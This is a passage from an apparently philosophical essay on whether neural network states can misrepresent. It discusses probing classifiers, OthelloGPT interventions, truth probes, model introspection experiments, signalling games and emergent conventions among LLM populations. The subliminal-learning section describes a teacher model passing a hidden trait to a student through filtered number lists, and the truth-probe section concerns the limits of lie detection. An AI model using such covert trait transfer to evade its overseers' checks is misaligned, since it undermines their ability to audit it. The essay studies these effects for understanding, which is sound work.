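If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb. A poor result is harder to interpret because a probe's performance also depends on the kind of probe and the data, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers edit its activations so that probes' predictions of that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the edit. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the edit removes information about singular and plural, both probabilities should move towards 50%.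 If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the edit has changed something else.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher edits BERT's activations until the probes give the true label, "noun", again leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, its earlier state misrepresented the word. Harding distinguishes this from a state that carries no information about parts of speech, which would have nothing to correct.

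No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every possible probe or hold every other property fixed. Harding advises training several probes for each property and controlling for a finite list of other properties, so the evidence is a matter of degree.

### Who decides what counts as better?

In the third test, the researcher supplies the true label and a measure of how well the model performs. Harding says she stipulates the task, so her notion of representation is relative to it. For example, suppose the vision model answers "yes" exactly when the horse state fires, and a researcher switches the state off for the 40 cows at night.

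| Task the researcher sets | Right answers before the edit | Right answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the image shows a horse | 940 | 980 |
| Say whether it shows a horse or a cow at night | 970 | 930 |

The same edit corrects 40 errors on the first task and creates 40 on the second. The test can therefore show that a state is wrong for a given task, but something outside the test, such as the model's training or the purpose people use the model for, has to determine the task.

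In a footnote to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers says he thinks that information and use help to determine what a state represents, whereas the third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, is a condition that any adequate theory of content has to meet. This seems right, because requiring that a state can be wrong rules out "whatever makes it fire" as its content but doesn't settle whether the content is "horse" or "horse or cow at night".

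Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not tie representation to success. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman's reason is that someone who orients a map of Toronto the wrong way will get lost every time, but still has a map of Toronto.

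The example also shows a gap in Harding's third test. If the map has a street in the wrong place and the traveller's misreading happens to cancel the error, correcting the map would make her journey worse, so the test would not count the map as wrong. Harding allows for such cases by saying that an incorrect representation typically, but not always, harms performance. A researcher who looks only at a model's failures will miss wrong states that do no damage.

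### A board that nobody showed the network

The best-known experiment on learned states uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in one game.

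Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in a game from the moves so far. It received only lists of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, with no board, rules or colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a copy trained on about 110,000 tournament games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

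They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer.

A probe with its own layer might compute some of the result itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns. If the activations preserved only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board. The probe did much worse on the activations of an untrained network, which also preserve information about the moves, and this counts against that explanation. But training might have stored the moves in a form that made the board easier to compute.

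So Li and colleagues intervened. They chose one disc, for example a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported it as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L is the probe's loss measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board rather than on the real one. It could do this even for boards that no legal game can reach, as Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026).

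This is good evidence for Harding's first two criteria. It also comes close to the third, because the researchers produced a state that was wrong about E6 and led to illegal moves, but they introduced that error themselves. Harding's third test starts with an illegal move the network made without intervention, looks for a square that its state has wrong, and checks whether correcting that square in the state makes the network's move legal. The copy trained on tournament games makes enough illegal moves to try this test.

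Some of those moves may have another cause. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on tournament games can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Lin and colleagues found that Othello networks choose moves partly by applying many narrow rules. A network could therefore represent every square correctly and still apply a bad rule.

### Black discs or my discs?

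Researchers later found they had been using the wrong labels. Linear probes do well when each disc is labeled by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by its color. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) credits this finding to a 2023 paper by Nanda and others, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

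Arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is m × t. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from a state that records m, even if it also records t.

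*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement on the original network and found these accuracies:

| Labels for each square | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

It also estimated how well one could do by tracking where players had placed discs and ignoring every change of colour. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, while the linear probe for mine and theirs recovered 92% of the possible improvement over it. Pushing the activations along the new directions also changed the network's moves, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

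When the squares are labelled "black" and "white", a linear reading of the network's activations is wrong about a quarter of them. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs", the error rate falls to about 1.4%. Researchers concluded that the network's states were never about black and white, which is surely a better explanation than that the network often mistakes white discs for black ones. But they reached this conclusion by choosing labels that made most of the errors disappear. Taken to its limit, that method would count a state as being about whatever activates it, leaving no errors at all. Researchers stop at "mine" and "theirs" because these labels are simple and have a place in the rules of Othello.

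In this case, the word "black" could only have come from the researchers. If white moved first in Othello and the four opening discs swapped colours, the possible lists of moves would be exactly the same as in ordinary Othello. Training a network on these lists therefore couldn't tie a state to black discs rather than white ones. The swap doesn't change which discs belong to the mover and which belong to the opponent.

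The standard for "mine" also comes from the game. A computer program worked out the correct board from the rules, and the probes' error rates are measured against that board. Nobody played the 20 million random games with real discs, so a state that is wrong about E6 is wrong only relative to what the rules imply for that list of moves. Training used the same rules less directly, through data that contained only legal games and didn't label any moves as illegal. A network with the wrong state for E6 would therefore tend to make worse predictions.

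### Does the network notice an illegal move?

So far, an outside observer has compared the network's states with a correct board, much as a driver finds that her fuel gauge is stuck. Some philosophers, such as Wu, also want the system itself to register that a state is wrong.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for traces of illegal moves inside the Othello network. They distinguished three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing a disc that traps no opposing discs, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and the three kinds from each other.

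They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations z travel from one move to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares each step with the usual step at that point in a legal game. It then compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it, and gives a high score if the steps have become unusually short. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scores the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 76% for illegal moves that trap no discs and about 60% for moves onto occupied squares. Overall performance rose to about 75% when Cao and colleagues first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a mixture of a few features from a large set.

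These are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for later. Their detector is also outside the network. A mechanic can hear that a car has the wrong petrol without the engine itself having detected a mistake. To show that the network detects a broken rule, one would have to find a later part of it that depends on this signal and responds to the violation.

Li and colleagues found something closer to correction. When they changed the model's representation of the board in one layer, the next layer partly reversed the change, because it also drew on the unedited activations for earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) observes that changing a single layer still had some effect on the predicted moves, so the restoration isn't complete.

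The later layers do move a false state towards the true one, but they may simply add the same update they would have added to a correct state, without comparing anything. The restoration therefore doesn't by itself show that the model detects an error. A better candidate for self-correction would be a component that is active only when the board state conflicts with the earlier moves, and whose removal stops the board state from being restored.

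### Probes for truth

With language models, researchers have looked for a state that tracks whether a statement is true. One approach, which Azaria and Mitchell tried in 2023, is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues had proposed a method without such labels in 2022. They gave a model a statement and its negation, and looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, make this sum small:

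(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if the probe gives one of the statements a probability of 0.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes trained on labelled affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", did not reliably sort negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". The method without labels has a different weakness, because adding "not" reverses many properties besides truth. In the earlier example of the medical myth, most people believe that antibiotics cure colds and reject the negation. A probe for popular belief would give the statement a probability of 1 and its negation 0, so the sum that the method minimizes would be zero, its best possible value.

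Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the trouble with negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth affects a model's activations along two directions. Let s be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else, the activations are roughly

s g + s n q

where g is a direction for truth in general and q is a direction whose sign flips with negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the mixture g + q. If g and q are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is s(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²), which is zero when they are equally long. The probe then has nothing to go on, although the model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones perfectly well. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can pick out g, and with this correction they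 separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

As with the black discs, the errors came from how the researchers read the state. This makes it hard to discover that a model has a false belief. When a truth probe classifies "antibiotics cure colds" as true, the probe may be poor, it may have found a direction that represents popular belief, or the model may have a state that is wrong about antibiotics. Training the probe on correct labels makes the third case harder to detect, because it favors any direction that classifies the myth as false, even if the model's answers depend on a different direction that classifies it as true.

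Interventions help here because they can show which direction the model's answers depend on. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a state must be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model before researchers call it a belief. Coherence and use are facts about the model, but accuracy requires somebody to decide which statements are true and that the state should match truth rather than popularity.

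### When a model reports on its own states

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, also tested whether a language model's answers about itself depend on its internal states, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might insert a thought in this way and asked whether it noticed one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and almost never claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing.

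The model's report can be right or wrong in this experiment, because Lindsey knew what he had inserted. But the report describes an internal state, and the experiment doesn't make that state right or wrong about anything. The state is labeled "bread" because Lindsey used that word to produce it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a system can detect its own errors. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as though the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the word's concept into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it.

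The model seems to have compared what it wrote with what it had been about to write. That goes further than anything in the Othello experiments, because the model treats one of its own outputs as a mistake, using its own earlier state as the standard. The output can fail this check, unlike the entries of Wittgenstein's diarist, but the check doesn't test the earlier state. When Lindsey planted a false earlier state, the model checked its reply against that state and found nothing wrong. The check can therefore detect a mismatch between a state and an output, but it can't show that the state was right about the world.

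*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) repeated the first experiment on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also got 20%. But performance collapsed when the researchers changed the prompt or offered the model a list of concepts to choose from. The same model could rate the strength of the inserted vector on a four-point scale with up to 70% accuracy. A model may therefore detect that something has disturbed its activations more easily than it can identify what the disturbance is about. If so, it detects something closer to thin information than to the content of a state.

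### Do language models meet the theories of representation?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do well on the main philosophical theories. By a representation they mean an internal state with truth conditions, or one that refers to something, so they are claiming that models have thick information. They go through five conditions that theories place on such states:

- They carry information about the world.
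- They cause the system's behaviour.
- They take part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They result from a process of selection.

They use the Othello network as their main example for the first two conditions and as one example for the third. For structure, they describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave the language model GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After examples that used only north and east, GPT-3 could also answer correctly for south and west. For selection, they compare training with evolution.

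Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states, and found that the activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. In a simplified example, someone picks a fair coin or a two-headed coin, each with probability 0.5, and tosses it three times. After three heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed is 1 / (1 + 1/8), or about 0.89. If a model's internal state encoded 0.7, that would be too low. But 0.7 would be correct if the two-headed coin were picked only about 23% of the time, so we have to know which process the internal state is supposed to track before we can call it wrong.

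The main objection to their argument is that the five conditions come from different theories, so a state that meets all five may not meet the full requirements of any one theory. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that a matching structure doesn't determine what a state is about, and Patel and Pavlick's experiment shows why. When they rotated the directions so that the right answers no longer matched the ordinary meanings of the words, GPT-3 adapted from a few examples. The same structure fitted both sets of answers, and which set was correct depended on the prompt.

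They could reply that the conditions do more together. Structure narrows down what a state might be about, interventions show whether the system uses it, and selection supplies the standard for being right or wrong. This account of the Othello network is plausible if the same state meets all three conditions. It doesn't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander about which standard selection supplies.

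Goldstein and Levinstein accept some of these limits. They say that exactly what models represent is an open question, that the rules of Othello are like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree. Their case is strong against the view that language models contain only memorised text, but it is weaker as a case for truth conditions, because only the condition about selection concerns what a state is supposed to do.

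### A log of a model's beliefs

Chalmers wants researchers to identify a model's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case, and not just single concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be one the model believes, aims to make true, or is considering for the sake of argument. He proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

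Current methods can read only some propositions from a model's internal states. Feng and colleagues combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country to read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Each probe needs examples where the truth is known, which are easy to get in Othello or a made-up story but much harder to get elsewhere.

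Meng and colleagues edited a model to change its answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a change of belief. But when other researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The edit clearly changed something the model used, but it is less clear whether that was a belief about the tower or a tendency to continue certain phrases in a particular way.

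To write the log, researchers would need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers thinks the best candidates combine information with use. Theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use work better for those concepts but leave too much content undetermined. Most current theories are externalist, so researchers would need facts about the model's environment as well as its activations. Where those facts are missing, he suggests using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

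He avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds by counting simpler states as attitudes in a broad sense. On this view, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. But a thermostat stuck at 60 is wrong only by a standard that information and use do not supply. The same is true of the fuel gauge.

Whether a state of the Othello network trained on tournament games is right or wrong can depend on how researchers log it. Suppose one researcher logs a state as "the disc on E6 is mine", and another logs it as "according to this record, the disc on E6 is mine". Both logs predict the same probe readings and the same moves after every edit. Now suppose the record contains a misprint, so that the disc on E6 was black on the table but is white according to the written moves. The network's state will match the record, which makes it wrong on the first log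 and right on the second. Editing the network again would not help the researchers choose between the logs, because they already agree about everything the state does.

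## Can models form a practice among themselves?

No other system uses the Othello network's state for E6, so no exchange between systems could settle whether that state is about the disc or the written record. But models can work in groups and send one another signals that people never gave a meaning. If a human community can give its words a standard of correctness, perhaps a group of models can do the same for its signals.

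### Two lamps and two vans

In 1969, David Lewis described how a convention can arise without anyone agreeing to it in words. Suppose a sorting machine reads the address on each parcel, and half the parcels go north and half go south. The sorter can light a red lamp or a blue one. A loading machine sees only the lamp and puts the parcel in the north van or the south van. Both machines score a point if the parcel goes into the right van, and neither does otherwise. Philosophers call this a signalling game.

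Lewis's players choose rationally. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or trial-and-error learning, so the players can be very simple. In a trial-and-error version, the sorter has a bowl for each address, each holding one red ball and one blue ball. It draws a ball from the bowl for the parcel's address, lights the lamp of that colour and puts the ball back. The loader has a bowl for each lamp, each holding one "north" ball and one "south" ball. After every success, each machine takes the bowl it used and adds another ball of the kind it drew.

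At first, every parcel has an even chance of reaching the right van. Suppose the first success comes when the sorter lights the red lamp for a north parcel. Two of the three balls in the sorter's north bowl are now red, and two of the three in the loader's red bowl say "north". For a south parcel, lighting the red lamp would now work one time in three, and lighting the blue lamp one time in two, so the sorter's south bowl will tend to fill with blue balls even though no south parcel has reached the right van yet. The machines will probably settle on red for north and blue for south. If the first success had come from lighting the blue lamp for a north parcel, they would probably have settled on the opposite convention, which works just as well.

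Skyrms measures the information in a signal σ by how much it changes the probability of each state S:

log₂ [ P(S | σ) / P(S) ]

For the red lamp, this gives the following.

| Stage | Probability of "north" given red | Bits about "north" | Bits about "south" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any success | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first success | 0.57 | 0.19 | −0.22 |
| Settled convention | 1 | 1 | −∞ |

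Once the convention settles, the red lamp raises the probability of "north" from 0.5 to 1, which is one bit of information, and rules out "south". On Skyrms's account, a signal's content is whatever it doesn't rule out, so the red lamp means that the parcel is going north. People chose the addresses and the scoring, but nobody assigned the lamps these meanings.

This looks a lot like meaning as use. Correia (2019), in *Meaningful play*, argues that signalling games allow a systematic study of meaning that broadly fits Wittgenstein's later picture of language as a changing practice. But the games can help explain how a model's learned states could be right or wrong only if a signal can be wrong.

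### A mistake or a new convention?

Suppose that after months of settled use, the sorter lights the red lamp for a south parcel. It may have made a mistake, or it may have taken the first step towards a new convention.

On Skyrms's account, lighting the red lamp for a south parcel can't count as a mistake. If the sorter does so for 2 of every 100 south parcels, the red lamp raises the probability of "north" only to about 0.98. The lamp no longer rules out "south", so its content becomes "north or south", which is true of every parcel. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, showed that Skyrms's account, like Dretske's, doesn't allow for false signals, because a signal excludes a state only if the sender never uses it in that state.

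Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual state. A separating equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which each state of the world has its own signal and the sender uses that signal only in that state. If the sorter lights the red lamp for 2 south parcels in 100, the nearest separating equilibrium is still the one with red for north, so the red lamp still means "north" and is false on those two occasions.

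Whether a deviation is a mistake therefore depends on how common such deviations are. Suppose the sorter begins to reverse the lamps and the loader changes in step with it. In March, the sorter reverses them for 40 of every 100 parcels. The old convention is still nearer, so the 40 reversed signals are errors. In April, it reverses them for 60 of every 100. The opposite convention is now nearer, so the 60 reversed signals are correct and the other 40 are wrong. The same lamp on the same kind of parcel became correct because of what the machines did with other parcels. Birch also accepts that "nearest" can mean different things, such as requiring the smallest change in behaviour or taking the shortest time to reach. When these measures give different results, he suggests, there may be no fact about which equilibrium is nearest.

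Birch's account handles deception well. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a sender is either needy or healthy and can signal for water, which slightly reduces its own chance of survival. A relative then decides whether to give it any. Under some conditions, the population settles into a mixture in which needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. If half the senders are needy and a third of the healthy ones signal, a signal raises the probability of need from 0.5 to 0.75. The signal rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. Birch's account takes the signal's content from the nearest separating equilibrium, which is usually one in which only needy senders signal, so a healthy sender's signal is false.

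Birch uses such cases to argue that not every false signal comes from a malfunction. A healthy sender that gets water by signalling may be working properly, because the deception helps it.

Birch himself raises the serious objection that the account works only after somebody has listed the possible states. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. The alarm is false if the list separates leopards from cheetahs, but true if it has a single entry for large cats. Birch calls this the partition problem and says he has no solution to it. The problem doesn't arise for the parcels, because whoever wrote the scoring distinguished exactly two addresses. But for a learned state that nobody designed, we again have to choose between "horse" and "horse or cow at night". *The meaning of biological signals* (Artiga, Birch and Martínez, 2020) still treated false content as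 a challenge for theories of this kind.

Another difficulty with treating the game as a shared practice is that the sorter and the loader coordinate without correcting each other. When a south parcel with a red lamp ends up in the north van, neither machine earns the point. The sorter may have lit the wrong lamp, or the loader may have failed to follow a change, but the score is the same either way, and neither machine treats the other as having done something wrong. Brandom's theory requires such correction, because on his account content comes from people holding one another to their commitments.

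Birch hopes that philosophers may eventually explain mental representation as signalling inside an animal. A similar explanation could apply to a single network, with an early layer as the sender, a later layer as the receiver, and a learned state as the lamp. But the standard would then come from training, which adjusts both layers according to the same final score. The layers, like the machines, wouldn't correct each other.

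### Populations of language models

Researchers have had artificial agents invent codes for decades. In 1995, Luc Steels studied how a group of agents could build up a shared vocabulary. In 2016, Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni trained two neural networks on a game in which one network received a pair of pictures and sent a symbol, and the other used the symbol to choose the right picture. As with the lamps, a code developed because both networks were rewarded for a correct choice.

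In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) looked for conventions among language models. Most of their groups consisted of 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picked two copies at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both copies gained 100 points, and if they didn't, both lost 50. Each copy had a record of its own last five games, but its instructions didn't mention a group.

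With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by about round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement at a similar speed.

The letter a group chose was not always predictable from its members' initial preferences. When the list contained only Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no record chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Yet all 40 groups of these copies settled on M. Ashery and colleagues traced the difference to how the model responds to its record. A copy that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next 85% of the time, but a copy that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. The preference appeared only after the copies had played one another, although it still followed from how each copy responded to its own record.

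They also planted agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention.

| Model | Group size | Planted agents needed to replace M | Planted agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups starting with Q switched to M without any planted agents. These numbers come from only ten runs for most conditions and three for Llama 3, but the range is wide. One planted agent in 48 was enough to switch the group in one case, and in another it took two thirds of the group.

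Suppose five planted copies of Claude play Q in a group that has settled on M, and the group then switches to Q. Nothing in the game makes Q a mistake before the switch or M a mistake after it. Although Ashery and colleagues call the letters names, there is no object for them to name, so a letter can't be false of anything. When they discuss how to check whether the models understood the task, they say that "a notion of error is undefined" in tasks of this kind, because any letter on the list is an acceptable answer. Birch's proposal doesn't help here because it needs states of the world for the signals to match.

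The 50-point penalty looks more like a sanction, but the program imposes it, not another agent, and it falls equally on the player who kept to the convention and the one who broke it. The copies' early behaviour doesn't look like correction either, because each copy is adapting to its partner rather than holding it to a rule. After a match in the first game, copies of Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch they changed it 97.3% of the time. If one player has chosen Q and the other M, both will usually switch, and they would mismatch again if they met in the next game.

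So the study is good evidence of coordination but not of correction. Human conventions may also begin as coordination alone. Perhaps people first drove on the right only to avoid collisions, and later began to blame those who drove on the left. But Brandom's theory requires that blame, and the agents in the game have no way to express any.

The models also already carry human usage from their training text, including what it means to be a player and to score points. When Ashery and colleagues let copies of Llama 3 choose from the entire alphabet, the copies overwhelmingly chose A before they had any record of earlier rounds.

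### When something passes without a convention

Models can also affect one another without coordinating. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) took the activations that a question produced in one language model, converted them into a second model's format and inserted them into that model as it wrote freely. In one of the three pairs of models, the second model's text was closer to the original question than to any of 19 others in 7 of 30 trials, by that model's own measure of similarity. This never happened when the inserted activations came from a different question. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the other two pairs showed no effect.

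Even in the successful trials, the second model usually didn't answer the question. When it received a state from "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle. When it received a state from a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle was transferred but not its meaning.

It is less clear that the second model got anything wrong. If the inserted state meant "How many wheels does a bicycle have?", then writing about legs was a misunderstanding. But in the second model the state may have stood for something vaguer, such as a question about counting parts, and then legs would be a reasonable response. We notice a divergence because we know the English question that produced the state. The models have no arrangement between them that could determine which reading is correct. They didn't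 coordinate or correct each other, since neither adjusted to the other and a separate network, trained by the researcher, converted the state.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then tended to name the cat as its favourite animal.

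They attributed the transfer to the teacher and the student having started from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's overall, so the student also acquires the love of cats. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary.

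Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. When students learned from the teacher's number lists, though, this transfer was usually much weaker than when teacher and student came from the same model. When both came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students had a preference that strong, and the median gain was 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

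The effect can also be fragile. In one experiment by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*), a student named the wolf about 50% of the time with the standard opening instruction from its training, and 13% without it. They found no transfer when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues found some transfer in a small model.

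The number lists carry information about the teacher the way the shout in the theatre carried information about the shouter's sore throat. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their fit with the prompt, seems to matter more there. A list of numbers doesn't mean that cats are the best animals, so a student that ends up preferring owls hasn't misread it.

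The training sets a standard for which number comes next, but not for which animal to like. The student adjusts to the teacher, but the teacher never adjusts in return, so the preference spreads without the coordination that a convention requires in Lewis's sense.

### What would correction look like?

In a group of models that corrected one another, a departure from the group's use would have to bring a response that differs from the response to ordinary bad luck. Suppose the sorting and loading machines are language models, and a third model watches them. The sorter lights the red lamp for a south parcel, but the loader happens to put it in the right van. If the watcher objects anyway, although the parcel arrived and nobody lost a point, it is reacting to the use of the lamp and not to the cost. Several further observations would strengthen the case:

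- The objection goes to the sorter and not to the loader, so the group distinguishes the one who misused the signal from the one who suffered from it.
- The sorter returns to the old use because of the objection, and not because of the score.
- The sorter can contest the objection, for example by showing that the address really was in the north, and the watcher then withdraws it.

The last of these matters most. If an objection could never be mistaken, the group would be no better off than Wittgenstein's diarist.

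The signal would also have to be new. When one chatbot tells another that antibiotics don't cure colds, it corrects an English sentence, and the standard comes from English speakers. An experiment would need signals like the lamps, with no history of human use, and instructions that don't ask the models to correct one another. The particular use the models enforced would then be their own, even if, as a sceptic could say, they had learned the habit of correcting rule-breakers from human text.

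None of the 2026 studies described here provides such evidence, and none was designed to. The nearest thing to it is a training method that Tang and colleagues used in some of their experiments, in which the student writes a text and the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text serve as the target. At each step, the training reduces the sum

Σ p_student log₂ ( p_student / p_teacher )

over all the possible next pieces. If the student gives two continuations equal probability and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.32 bits, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. Here one model's output really does determine how another model's output changes.

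This is correction only in a weak sense. A program makes the comparison, and the teacher doesn't respond to any justification the student could produce. The teacher also can't be wrong, because the student is trained only to match it. In these experiments, Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to favour bears, and the students picked up the preference although their training texts never mentioned bears. By the method's standard, a student that didn't pick up the preference would have been wrong.

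A real practice among models would first set a standard of correctness for the signals they exchanged. That standard would apply to their internal states only if the models exchanged those states directly and could object to some of them. Cárdenas Piepereit's second model received a state directly from another model but had no way to object to it.

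## Where does the distinction between thin and thick information fail?

If models objected to one another's signals, a misused signal would be a clear case of thick information, because it could be wrong and a practice would determine when. Smoke is a clear case of thin information. Many states are harder to classify. Applying the distinction sometimes puts a state in the wrong category, sometimes divides one state into a thin part and a thick part, and sometimes gives no answer without more facts.

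### Dogs among cats

Suppose a unit in a vision model receives only pictures of dogs and cats, and fires on 90% of the dogs and 10% of the cats. If half of 1,000 pictures show dogs, it fires on 450 dogs and 50 cats, so a picture that makes it fire has a 90% chance of showing a dog. If only 1% show dogs, the same unit fires on 9 dogs and 99 cats, and the chance is about 8%.

Philosophers who think representation requires "carrying information" disagree about what that takes. Sprevak (2020) compares three proposals in *Two Kinds of Information Processing in Cognition*, and they give different results here.

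| The firing carries the information that there is a dog if the chance of a dog, given the firing, is | Half are dogs | 1% are dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Dretske) | No, 90% | No, 8% |
| High, where past use helps to settle what counts as high (Millikan) | Probably, 90% | Probably not, 8% |
| Higher than when the unit doesn't fire (Shea; Scarantino and Piccinini) | Yes, 90% against 10% | Yes, 8% against 0.1% |

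The measures in bits don't agree either. Mutual information falls from 0.53 bits in the first population to about 0.02 in the second. But Skyrms's measure, which compares the probability of a dog before and after the firing, rises from 0.85 bits to about 3.1. It rises because a firing makes a dog 1.8 times as probable in the first population and about 8 times as probable in the second.

The figures of 90% and 10% also depend on the population, even though neither measures how common dogs are. If the unit fires on 95% of large dogs and 70% of small ones, it fires on 90% of all dogs only when four in five are large.

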